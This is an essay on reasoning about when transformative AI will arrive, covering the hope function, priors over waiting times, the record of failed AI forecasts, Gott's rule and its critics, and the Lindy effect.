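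Some forecasters in the same community have missed badly. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, lists several misses by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had expected that nanotechnology would cause human extinction in the near term and that his own team would be able to build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel concludes that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky about the danger from AI, but adds that nothing in the post implies people shouldn't "freak out", because it mostly leaves aside the arguments for the danger. Garfinkel is right to use the track record this way, because a bad record is a reason to stop taking someone's word and to look at the arguments or find another source instead.

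### The letter in the desk

A missed date can also lower the probability we should give to the event ever happening, while raising the probability that it happens in the next period.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a puzzle about a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80 percent of the time and somewhere else the other 20 percent. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing.

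The easiest solution is to imagine ten equally likely places for the letter, eight in the desk and two elsewhere. Each drawer found empty rules out one place. After seven empty drawers, three places remain, and only one of them is in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 0.8 to 1/3, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.1 to 1/3.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
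|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With *n* drawers, a starting probability *L* that the letter is in the desk, and *i* drawers found empty so far, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer is *L*/(*n* − *iL*). The chance that it is anywhere in the desk is that number multiplied by the *n* − *i* drawers still to open. The chance for the next drawer is the hazard rate of the search, and it rises for the same reason as in the earlier example of a milestone expected within twenty years.

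Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist waiting for a possible call from a dean between ten and eleven. He was putting flies to sleep in batches to examine them, and an interruption would let a batch wake up and escape. By half past ten, he rightly thought the dean was less likely to call at all, but he was also right to be more nervous about starting each new batch.

Most people find this hard. Of 61 students who answered questions about the desk or a similar problem about a late bus, only 12 saw that the long-run chance falls while the immediate chance rises, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. Two thirds of the answers held one of the probabilities fixed. Some students kept the chance for the desk at 80 percent however many drawers were empty. Others kept every drawer at 10 percent, so the chance for the desk dropped by ten points with each empty drawer. Several seemed to be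 guarding against the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of tails makes heads more likely. But unlike coin tosses, the drawers aren't independent, so finding one empty changes the chances for the others.

Drawing the two other places as locked drawers helped a lot. In a later group of 109 students, 56 percent of the answers to this version were correct. None of these students then solved the bus problem, although the arithmetic was the same.

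The rising chance of finding the letter on the next try depends on not opening the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has tried and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, the probability that the letter is in her desk is still 0.61, because she may have missed several drawers, but her chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 0.1 to 0.076. Both probabilities keep falling toward zero as her search continues to fail.

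AI researchers learn from failures and drop methods that don't work, but they have also set aside an approach that later succeeded. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simple neural networks of the time could solve only a very limited range of problems. Networks with many layers existed from the 1970s, but they became the leading method only around 2010, when researchers had large collections of data, fast parallel chips and better training techniques. Nobody knows how many possible methods there are, so we can't calculate the chance of success next year from the number of past failures. But a long search does not necessarily make success next year less likely.

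### When a late event means a longer wait

How much longer we should expect to wait for an event depends on how long such waits usually last. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) compared three kinds of prior, which is how likely someone thinks each possible total duration is before observing anything. In their model, an observer comes across something at a random point in its life, learns how long it has lasted so far, and guesses the total. The guess is the median, so the true total is equally likely to be longer or shorter.

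With a power-law prior, most cases are short and a few are extremely long. The best guess for the total is then a fixed multiple of the time so far, so the expected remaining wait grows as time passes. If the prior probability of a total *T* is proportional to *T* to the power −γ, the multiple is 2 to the power 1/γ. With a bell-shaped prior, most totals lie near an average, as human life spans do, and the expected remaining wait shrinks as time passes. With an Erlang prior, long totals become rare much faster than with a power law, and the best guess adds a fixed amount to the time so far, so the expected remaining wait stays the same.

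| Prior | Example | Time so far | Expected further time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Waiting on hold | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Power law | Waiting on hold | 23 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| Erlang | A pharaoh's reign | 3 years | 6.5 years |
| Erlang | A pharaoh's reign | 23 years | 6.5 years |
| Bell-shaped | A man's life | 18 years | About 57 years |
| Bell-shaped | A man's life | 51 years | About 24 years |

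Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested whether people make these distinctions. They asked 350 undergraduates short questions, such as how much a film that had earned $10 million so far would earn in total. Each student saw one starting value for each of five subjects. For life spans, film lengths, film earnings, the lengths of poems and the terms of members of Congress, the median answers matched the best possible predictions from real data. The students evidently used different rules for different subjects, and did not, for example, multiply a 75-year-old's age by the same factor as a film's earnings so far.

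For the pharaohs, the students assumed a distribution with the right shape but the wrong scale. They thought a typical reign lasted 30 years, so they would add about 12 years to the reign so far instead of 6.5. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students may have started from modern monarchs and not adjusted enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egypt. For time on hold, nobody had good data on the true distribution, so the numbers in the table come from the power law that best fitted the students' answers.

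The group may be more accurate than its members. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply with the same main title as the original paper, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) asked whether the results showed the wisdom of individuals or of crowds. A median can be right when most of the individual predictions are wrong, if their errors cancel out. The mathematics of the three priors doesn't depend on which explanation is correct.

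The assumption that observers come across the wait at a random moment needs changing for AI, because people who have followed the field since 1956 have watched the wait from the start. For them, a power-law prior still makes the expected remaining wait grow and a bell-shaped prior still makes it shrink, but an Erlang prior now makes it shrink somewhat too. The expected remaining wait stays the same if the chance of arrival is known and constant. A comment on an essay by Yudkowsky gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even after fifty failures or just before the roll that succeeds.

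So "it is late" can mean that the event will take longer still, that it will take as long as ever, or that it must be close. The students could choose well among these because they had seen many films and known many people. Nobody has seen a transformative AI arrive, so even the shape of the prior is open to argument, and people can reasonably disagree about which of these conclusions the past seventy years support.

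### The argument from past failed predictions

The popular version of the argument is about new technology in general. According to algon33, in *The doomers were right*, people say that critics have always predicted disaster from new technology, from books to television, and that the world has thrived anyway. The AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee, a comparison Alexander has criticized.

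The coffee example shows only that at least one fear was groundless. Someone looking for the opposite lesson could choose tobacco or leaded gasoline, where people worried too little. To get a base rate, one would have to choose cases without knowing their outcomes and count both the warnings that came true and those that did not.

Mitchell gives a much stronger argument, because she explains why AI predictions in particular should keep failing. It runs roughly as follows:

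1. People close to AI research have repeatedly predicted general machine intelligence within a generation or less, and have been wrong.
2. They were wrong for a lasting reason, which is that they misunderstood intelligence and so overrated their successes.
3. People who predict early dates today misunderstand it in the same ways.
4. Their dates are therefore probably too early as well.

Mitchell describes four such misunderstandings. People treat success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress toward the moon. People also assume that what is easy for humans must be easy for machines, but walking down a crowded sidewalk has turned out to be harder to automate than chess. They describe programs with words like "understand" and "read", and then take those words literally.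 And they think of intelligence as happening only in the brain, though much research suggests that human thought depends on the body and the emotions.

There is good evidence of a long record of missed predictions. Mitchell cites Claude Shannon, who said in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Mitchell also cites failed predictions of driverless cars by 2020. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted there would be ten million of them, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised that within a year more than a million Teslas would be able to drive themselves.

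Not all AI forecasts have been too early. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected most milestones later than they happened, and forecasters' dates for mathematics were decades too late. Anyone who discounts AI forecasts because those made in 1960 were too early should also consider the ones made in 2022 that were too late.

Evidence about long-range predictions outside AI is mixed. Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* looked at detailed predictions by three science fiction writers, mostly for thirty or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half of them right, Arthur C. Clarke had a similar rate, and Robert Heinlein got about 35 percent. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarizes a detailed review by Dan Luu, who concluded that the record of futurists is quite bad overall and that this counts against long-range forecasting today. *Futurism's Track Record*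 may explain part of the disagreement. It reports the impression, formed after tracking down many old predictions, that futurists were far better than educated opinion at seeing what would become possible, but often too optimistic about when. If that is right, a listener should discount the predicted dates more than the predicted events.

The claim that forecasters still misunderstand intelligence in the same ways has held up only in part. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that deep-learning systems often could not learn abstract concepts and apply them to new problems. AI produced hundreds of mathematical results in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general limit of that kind. Human thought may well depend on having a body, but a good deal of original science apparently does not, since these systems have none. This matters because AI could be transformative without resembling a human mind.

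Mitchell's points about physical skills and misleading names are better supported. She listed complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines, and AI reached research mathematics before anyone had confirmed that it could fold laundry as well as a person. She also pointed out that machines had outscored people on "reading comprehension" tests without being able to read as people do. Forecasters have since underestimated benchmark scores, while the effects on GDP and employment have stayed small, as one would expect if the benchmarks measure less than their names suggest.

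Yudkowsky (2017) partly agrees. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, he argues that the first impressive tasks AI achieves will be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue won at chess, observers learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. He thought AlphaGo was different, because its designers had applied fairly general methods to Go.

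Yudkowsky's main reply is that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as it does two years before. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the remark has a likelihood ratio near 1, so an expert who always says "decades away" is as uninformative as one who always says "soon".

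He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other named scores of 80 or 90 percent on a test of understanding pronouns, where the best result was then 50 to 60 percent. Within months, a new method had reached about 70 percent on that test.

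The Wright and Fermi examples are hand-picked, as is the coffee example, and Yudkowsky grants that many people who said "fifty years" were right. His examples weaken the case for expecting a long wait, but they don't support expecting a short one.

Alexander replies with an example in which a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning was sensible, because some dose had to be dangerous and nobody knew which. Alexander thinks AI is similar, since it must become powerful at some level of technology and gets closer to that level every year. He contrasts this with a pundit who predicts dictatorship at every election, when nothing makes dictatorship more likely each time.

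Alexander's drug comparison works for someone who already agrees that AI will become powerful eventually. Someone who doubts it will say that Alexander has assumed the point in dispute, and the comparison can't show that he is right. It also defends only cautious warnings. A doctor who had said that 100 milligrams would certainly kill the patient would have deserved to lose the patient's trust. Forecasters who were sure of human-level AI by 1980 deserved to lose trust for the same reason.

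The argument only justifies discounting particular forecasters. The discount should be large for someone who confidently names early dates and reasons as the optimists of the 1960s did, and small for someone who gives modest probabilities based on measured progress. Even ignoring a forecast completely only returns the listener to what they believed before hearing it, and that belief has to come from somewhere else.

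## Gott's rule: predicting the future from present age

In the summer of 1969, J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but as he recalled in *A grim reckoning* (1997), he told a friend that there was a 50 percent chance the Wall would stand for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, in November 1989.

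Gott published his reasoning in *Nature* in 1993. His method uses only a thing's age, which makes it tempting for predicting AI milestones, where people disagree about most things but know roughly how long they have been waiting.

### From a random moment to a formula

Gott assumed only that he had come to the Wall at a random moment in its existence. He was there on holiday, not to see it go up or come down. There was therefore a 50 percent chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. At the start of that half, a quarter of its life has passed, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters have passed, so its future is a third as long as its past. The Wall was eight years old, which gave a 50 percent chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years.

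In his *Nature* paper he used a 95 percent confidence level, the usual standard in science. The middle 95 percent of a life leaves out the first fortieth and the last fortieth. When one fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and when one fortieth remains, it is 1/39 as long. So something that has lasted T years has a 95 percent chance of lasting between T/39 and 39T more years. For the Wall in 1969, that range was about eleven weeks to 312 years.

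The same premise gives the chance of any further duration. A thing of age T will last at least t more years if its age is at most a fraction T/(T + t) of its whole life. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that life, the probability of this is the fraction itself:

P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t).

Under Gott's rule, the eight-year-old Berlin Wall had a 1/2 chance of standing at least eight more years and a 1/4 chance of standing at least 24 more. The median remaining time always equals the present age. The hazard rate falls with age, since the chance of ending within the next year is 1/(T + 1) at age T, or one in nine for the Wall and one in 101 for something a century old. The formula puts so much probability on very long futures that the mean remaining time is infinite, so only medians and intervals are useful.

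### When the thing that lasts is a wait

One can apply the rule to a milestone by treating the wait for it as the thing whose duration is predicted. Gott has used it this way. Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, describes asking him in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox would next win baseball's World Series. They had last won in 1917, so the wait had lasted 79 years. Gott gave a 95 percent chance that their next win would come more than two years later but before the year 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005.

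In October 1999 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter asked Gott about the next record one-day fall in the Dow Jones share index. The last record was 723 days old, and he told her to expect a new one between November 1999 and the end of 2076, unless people stopped recording the index first. The new record came in April 2000.

In Gott's account, a duration ends when the thing stops or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever comes first. The wait for an AI milestone could end without the milestone arriving if a catastrophe killed everyone who was waiting. So the formula's chance that the wait will end by some date is an upper limit on the chance that the milestone will arrive by then.

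### Gott's own tests

On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Gott looked up all 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway and called the theaters to ask how long each had been open. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reported that 40 had since closed, all within the 95 percent limits, and that the other four had outlasted their lower limits. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* came fairly close to its upper limit, since it had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, 32 times as long.

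He also tested the formula on the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. By July 2003 its predictions had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided, a success rate of 94.55 percent.

These results are good, but they support less than they seem to. In a large group chosen without regard to age, about 95 percent of the members should be in the middle 95 percent of their lives. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) imagines a fan at a baseball game who announces that half the crowd are in the first half of their lives, which interests no one. The fan then tells the 60-year-old in the next seat that he has a 50 percent chance of living to 120. The second claim does not follow from the first, but the rule is interesting because it makes claims like the second, about individual cases.

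The limits are also very wide. Caves (2000) pointed out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that anyone could write down a range that wide and be right just as often. A harder test would check the long futures that are quite likely under the formula. At the end of November 1999, *Cats* had run for 6,263 days. The formula gave it a one in five chance of running for at least 68.6 more years, but it closed less than ten months later.

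Gott's example of Bill Clinton shows how much other information can add. Clinton had been president for 127 days when the paper appeared. Gott compared the formula with two better-informed estimates, all at 95 percent:

| Information used | Further days in office |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Election dates, term limits and the fates of earlier presidents | 226 to 2,796 |

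Clinton left after 2,795 days, inside all three ranges. Gott compares the formula to a crude telescope that places a star in a large box. A better telescope places it in a smaller box, but this doesn't make the first one wrong. The comparison fairly describes how often the formula succeeds across many leaders. But somebody who knew that the Constitution limits presidents to two terms could hardly give Clinton a 2.5 percent chance of staying for more than 13 further years.

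### Caves's objections

Carlton Caves, a physicist who works on information theory, read about the rule in *The New Yorker* and decided that something had to be wrong with it. His main objection is that the assumption that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime stops being useful once we know its age.

In one of his examples, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after ticking for 30 minutes. The prisoner wakes from a drugged sleep and hears it ticking. While the prisoner can't see the dial, Gott's premise is right, since every moment in the half hour is equally likely. Then the prisoner sees from the dial that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's formula gives a two in three chance of at least ten more minutes and a one in two chance of at least twenty, but the prisoner has exactly ten. Similarly, Gott knew in 1969 that the Wall had gone up eight years earlier,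 so he was not at an unknown point in its life.

Caves says one should instead start with one's beliefs about how long such things last in total, rule out every duration shorter than the present age, and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If S is the survival function, the chance that something of age T lasts at least t more years is S(T + t)/S(T). This equals Gott's T/(T + t) only if survival is proportional to 1/T, so that half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age. Human lives don't follow this pattern, since almost everyone who reaches the age of one also reaches two, and nobody who reaches 80 lives to 160.

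Gott's second derivation adopts an idea from one of his critics. It starts with a prior under which a total duration of one to two years is as likely as one of ten to twenty, or of a hundred to two hundred. It then assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the thing's life. This makes very long totals less likely, because an observer would probably have found a very long-lived thing at a greater age. Together, the prior and this assumption give Gott's formula. Caves replies that a random observer is also more likely to come across long-lived things, because they are around for longer. The two effects cancel exactly, leaving the observer with the prior, minus any durations shorter than the thing's present age.

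Gott replies that the cancellation is right when people know the actual distribution of durations, but that his prior represents ignorance of the time scale. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, add that a person's starting beliefs can be about things that exist now, and such beliefs already include the extra chance of encountering a long-lived one. This reply seems sound, but the dispute makes little practical difference. Both sides reach the same formula for someone who has no idea of the time scale, and Caves calls Gott's rule the "best bet" in that situation, though they disagree about how often anyone is in it.

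Caves thinks the conditions that justify Gott's rule are rare. Loyalty to an institution changes over a generation or so, as do the people who run it, and a baseball team's fortunes change with its players and owners. In 1996, Gott's formula gave the White Sox a 10 percent chance of winning the World Series by 2005. Giving each of the 30 clubs an equal chance every year would have made it 26 percent. The White Sox won in 2005, which is weak evidence for the equal-chance method, with a likelihood ratio of 2.6. The better reason to prefer that method is that it uses the number of teams, a relevant fact that Gott's formula leaves out.

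Caves also accused Gott of offering a universal rule that ignores everything else people know. Monton and Kierland consider this uncharitable, because Gott has said that real data on lifetimes should take precedence. But Gott has been inconsistent. In the same 1997 article, he wrote that the formula is most useful where no such data exist and told readers they could use it to forecast their current relationship. For a couple married for 40 years, the formula gives a one in four chance that the marriage will last at least another 120 years.

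### The bet on six old dogs

Caves tried to settle the matter with bets. Late in 1999 he emailed his department asking for the ages of people's dogs, and he put a notarized list of the 24 dogs in his personnel file. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor.

By Gott's formula, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age at the time of the bet. Gott would win $2,000 if it did and lose $1,000 if it didn't, so each bet was worth an average of $500 to him, and all six were worth $3,000. His chance of losing money overall was only 7 in 64.

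Gott declined the bet. According to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), he said "I don't do bets" and objected that Caves had biased the sample. He argued that the formula should work for a dog picked at random from the list, or for all 24 together. When Gott checked in April 2000, every dog had outlived its lower limit, and only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were young enough that they might exceed their upper limits, so he expected a success rate of at least 92 percent. In 2008 Caves contacted the owners of the six old dogs and learned that all of them had died, which meant he would have won $6,000.

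Gott was right that Caves had picked unusual dogs. But anyone who uses the rule to make a prediction has to apply it to one thing of a known age and can't substitute the whole list. There is only one wait for transformative AI, and we know roughly how long it has lasted so far.

Still, the bet is a weak objection to using the rule for AI. Caves chose those six old dogs and offered those odds only because he knew how long dogs live. Nobody has a comparable figure for how long a civilization takes to develop transformative AI, so nobody can say whether seventy years is early or late in that process.

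### Geysers and Monton's change of mind

Monton and Kierland defend the rule with a story about a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about geysers. Clocks beside two geysers show that the first has been erupting for ten minutes and the second for ten years. Most people would expect the second to continue for longer, and would be astonished if it stopped while they were watching.

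The visitor in this story is as ignorant as the formula requires. If a clock turned out to count years instead of minutes, the visitor would change "minutes" to "years" in the prediction and keep the numbers. Real people are seldom willing to do that for every scale, because they know, for example, that no geyser will outlast its sun.

Monton and Kierland mainly defend a looser claim, that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely, though not necessarily by the amount Gott's formula gives. For example, a couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks. They accept that for some things, including human lives after infancy, a greater age makes a longer future less likely. The direction depends on the prior, as it did for films and pharaohs in the earlier experiment with students.

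Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, objected to making such predictions from ignorance at all. In *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (2003), he argued that the assumption that one is observing at a random moment is itself a factual claim with testable consequences, and that people who lack data should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that data can be hard to get and that people may need an estimate in the meantime. Both points have some merit for AI. Nobody can observe other arrivals of transformative AI, but there is plenty of evidence about earlier milestones and current progress.

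Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, criticized the use of Gott's rule to predict human extinction. They argued that its predictions are weaker than people tend to believe, that it wrongly assumes humanity will not last forever, that some versions conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument refutes itself. In January 2005 Monton added a note to the paper's web page saying that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right" when there is no other information.

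His later paper with Kierland shows that the formula does update consistently. A ten-year-old wait has a 1/4 chance of lasting at least 30 more years. It has a 1/2 chance of lasting at least ten more years and, if it does, a 1/2 chance of lasting at least another twenty, which also gives 1/4.

The complaint about lasting forever is harder to dismiss for AI. T/(T + t) shrinks toward zero as t grows, so the formula gives zero probability to a milestone never arriving. Gott defended this using the example of *Cats*, whose slogan was "Now and Forever". He argued that if the show did run forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would live in the distant future, so a person seeing it in 1993 would be extraordinarily unusual. This argument again relies on the premise that the person is observing at a random moment, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that premise. Someone who thinks a milestone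 may be impossible has to allow for that separately.

### Who asks about AI, and when

Gott would not apply his formula to a marriage at the wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland illustrate the problem with a tour bus that takes visitors to see a geyser start erupting. After several minutes, the visitors can't infer anything from the eruption's age about how long it will last, because they would have seen those minutes whether it was going to last an hour or years.

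For AI, the rule may instead overestimate the remaining wait. Many people who ask in 2026 when transformative AI will arrive do so because they have seen AI improve quickly. If such progress appears only toward the end of a wait, they are not asking at a random moment.

The effect could be large. Suppose people ask about a milestone only during the last quarter of the wait for it, and someone asks after 21 years. The usual formula gives the milestone even odds of arriving within another 21 years. If the question comes at a random moment in the last quarter, the milestone has even odds of arriving within three years, and the wait can last at most seven more.

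However, visible progress also prompted people to ask how long AI milestones would take in the 1950s, when computers were new and chess programs were improving. In 1957, Simon was not in the last quarter of the wait for a computer chess champion, and anyone wondering about human-level AI then was even further from its arrival. Finding out whether today's progress is different requires examining that progress directly.

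Gwern (2025), in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, jokes about the same problem. Users of the forum LessWrong had mentioned the doomsday argument, which predicts human extinction in a similar way, 44 times in 16 years, so by the argument's own logic they should stop in about 2041. Gwern forbids readers to apply the argument to the post in their replies, because a reply prompted by the post doesn't come at a random time.

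Even a person who is in a random position has to decide what the position is random among. In a forum discussion from 2018, *Greatest lower bound for AGI*, one contributor counted 62 years from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the next 62, or about 0.81 percent a year. That annual figure spreads the chance evenly, whereas Gott's formula puts about 1.6 percent on the first year and less on each later one. The contributor then supposed that the field doubles every five years and that the person asking is a random researcher, not someone at a random date. This gave a 50 percent chance of AGI within about five years and 75 percent within ten. The same premise therefore led to an even-odds date of either 2080 or 2023. (Counting research effort in place of years can be defended on other grounds, which do not depend on anyone's being a random researcher.)

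deBoer and Alexander face a similar choice in their disagreement about whether the present could be a special time. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer argues that a life of 100 years is a tiny part (about 0.03 percent) of a human history lasting at least 300,000, so people should be extremely skeptical that AI will transform civilization while they are alive. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander replies that this works for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any year, but that inventions come with technological progress, much of which is recent. He roughly estimates a 15 percent chance that the most exciting advance in history so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime, hundreds of times higher than 0.03 percent.

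Alexander also thinks that observations should quickly override any such starting figure. A baby has about a 0.05 percent chance of being born in Los Angeles, but one who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number.

### Does the rule prove too much?

In the 2018 discussion, another contributor objected that the argument "proves too much", because it gives roughly the same answer for any wait that began in the last century. In 2026, it gives similar odds for AGI, counting from 1956, and for a crewed Mars landing, counting from the first human spaceflight in 1961. It would also give the same odds as AGI for a perpetual-motion machine that inventors had been working on since 1956, although physics rules out such a machine.

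The first contributor replied that the principle does imply this, and that it is not always the best approach. It is consistent to give equal odds to things one knows equally little about, such as the contents of two sealed boxes, but nobody knows equally little about Mars, AGI and perpetual motion. For plays and magazines, Caves thought that current information, such as ticket sales or subscription trends, was far more useful than age. Measurements of what current AI systems can do play a similar role.

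The rule has trouble even with a single goal, because its estimate of the remaining wait is proportional to the time since a chosen start date. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop gives even odds of reaching the goal within the next 70 years, while counting from around 2010, when many-layered neural networks became the leading method, gives even odds within about 16 years. Someone using either date can claim to be at a random moment in the wait, so that premise gives no reason to prefer one date over the other.

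## The Lindy effect: when long survival predicts longer survival

Some things, such as books, seem to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. This is called the Lindy effect. One version of it gives exactly Gott's formula, T/(T + t), but from a claim about the things observed rather than from Gott's assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment.

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met. In 1964 Albert Goldman wrote in *The New Republic* that the comedians predicted a television comedian's future from the number of appearances so far. They thought a comedian had a fixed stock of material, which frequent appearances used up. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in 1982 for nearly the opposite claim, that a person's collected works will, on average, continue for as long again. In 2012 the writer Nassim Taleb extended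 the claim to everything without a natural limit on its life. Taleb wrote that a book in print for forty years can expect another forty, and that if it survives ten more, it can then expect another fifty.

An AI milestone survives as long as nobody reaches it. If the Lindy effect holds for AI milestones, one that has been open for forty years will probably stay open longer than one proposed last year.

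### The power law

The simplest mathematical form of the effect is a power law. Suppose everything in a group lasts at least t₀ years, and the share that lasts at least t years is

S(t) = (t/t₀)^(−α),

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly survival falls. For something of age T, dividing S(T + t) by S(T), as Caves does, cancels the t₀ and gives

P(at least t more years) = (T/(T + t))^α.

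With α = 1, this is Gott's rule. The hazard rate at age T is α/T, so it halves whenever the age doubles. The mean remaining life is T/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. For a forty-year-old book, the formulas give:

| α | Median further life | Mean further life | Chance of ending within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 120 years | Infinite | 11% |
| 1 | 40 years | Infinite | 20% |
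| 2 | About 17 years | 40 years | 36% |

Taleb's example needs α = 2, the only value at which the mean further life always equals the age. But a few very long-lived books pull that mean up, and half of all forty-year-old books would go out of print within 17 years. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that the mean and the median can't both always equal the age, so an exact statement of the rule has to use one or the other. Gott's rule uses the median. Lifetimes must follow a power law in either version. Ord credits this result to Eliazar's *Lindy's Law* (2017).

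John Cook points out in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* that the same formula makes unfinished projects look discouraging. If a project needs at least one year and α is 2, its expected length at the start is two years. If it is still unfinished after three years, it can be expected to take three more, which is longer than the original estimate for the whole project.

### Why the hazard rate can fall when nothing gets sturdier

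Taleb connects the effect with things that gain strength from shocks and so become more robust as they age. Ord's main result is that the effect also appears without any gain in robustness, when hazard rates are constant but differ from case to case, or when nobody knows the constant rate.

Suppose there are 100 unsolved problems. Half are easy, with a 20 percent chance of a solution each year, and half are hard, with a 1 percent chance. These chances never change. In the first year, people should expect to solve ten easy problems and half of a hard one, so the average hazard rate is 10.5 percent. The easy problems then run out:

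| Years so far | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Average hazard rate | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 10.5% | 10 years |
| 5 | 16.4 | 47.5 | 5.9% | 40 years |
| 10 | 5.4 | 45.2 | 3.0% | 58 years |
| 20 | 0.6 | 40.9 | 1.3% | 68 years |
| 40 | 0.0 | 33.4 | 1.0% | 69 years |

The problems that remain are mostly the hard ones, even though no problem has become harder. The same calculation works for a single problem of unknown type, using probabilities instead of counts. After ten years without a solution, the odds that the problem is easy have fallen from even to about 1 to 8.

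Ord replaces the two rates with a continuous range. An observer believes that the hazard rate k is constant and equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum K. For a given k, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−kt). Averaging this over all the possible values of k gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

When t is large, e^(−Kt) is almost zero and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), which is a power law with α = 1. If K is 20 percent a year, for example, S is about 0.10 after 50 years and 0.05 after 100. Something that has lasted 50 years therefore has an even chance of lasting another 50. This is Gott's rule again, but it now comes from uncertainty about the rate, and it doesn't matter when anyone asks. (Laplace's rule of succession is the equivalent for separate trials.)

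The effect can appear even when each case becomes more likely to end as it gets older. Suppose the hazard rate is kt^β and only the scale k is unknown. Ord finds that survival eventually follows a power law with α = β + 1. If the hazard rate doubles whenever the age doubles, β is 1 and α is 2. So an observer can know that a problem gets easier to solve every year and still expect a longer further wait with each year it stays unsolved. Each failure is evidence that the problem is one of the harder ones, and that evidence outweighs the yearly improvement.

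Ord also gives conditions under which the effect disappears. If the hazard rate grows exponentially, as it does in later human life, uncertainty about its scale is no longer enough to produce the effect. The effect also fades if the rate can't be arbitrarily close to zero. This is why the median further wait in the table stops growing at 69 years, the typical wait for a problem with a 1 percent chance each year.

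### Where the effect appears in data

Ord distinguishes two kinds of Lindy effect. The first is a pattern in observed lifetimes, which data can confirm or refute, and the data are mixed. The second is a pattern in an observer's estimates, and it depends on the observer's prior.

Among fossil marine animals, older genera (groups of related species) were more likely to survive extinctions than younger ones. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the genera had grown tougher with age. In their model, each genus has a fixed toughness, which luck raises or lowers at each extinction. The model then removes the weakest genera, as many as really died out. They fitted only the size of the luck factor, and the predicted survival rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. Letting toughness grow steadily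 with age did not measurably improve the fit. Individual genera may still have toughened, but Ord's explanation accounts for the overall pattern without it.

Other fossils show different patterns. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that age had no effect on insect extinctions in stable periods, but that older groups were more likely to die out in the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. In *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, Johnson (2025) considers it unclear whether young species generally have higher extinction rates.

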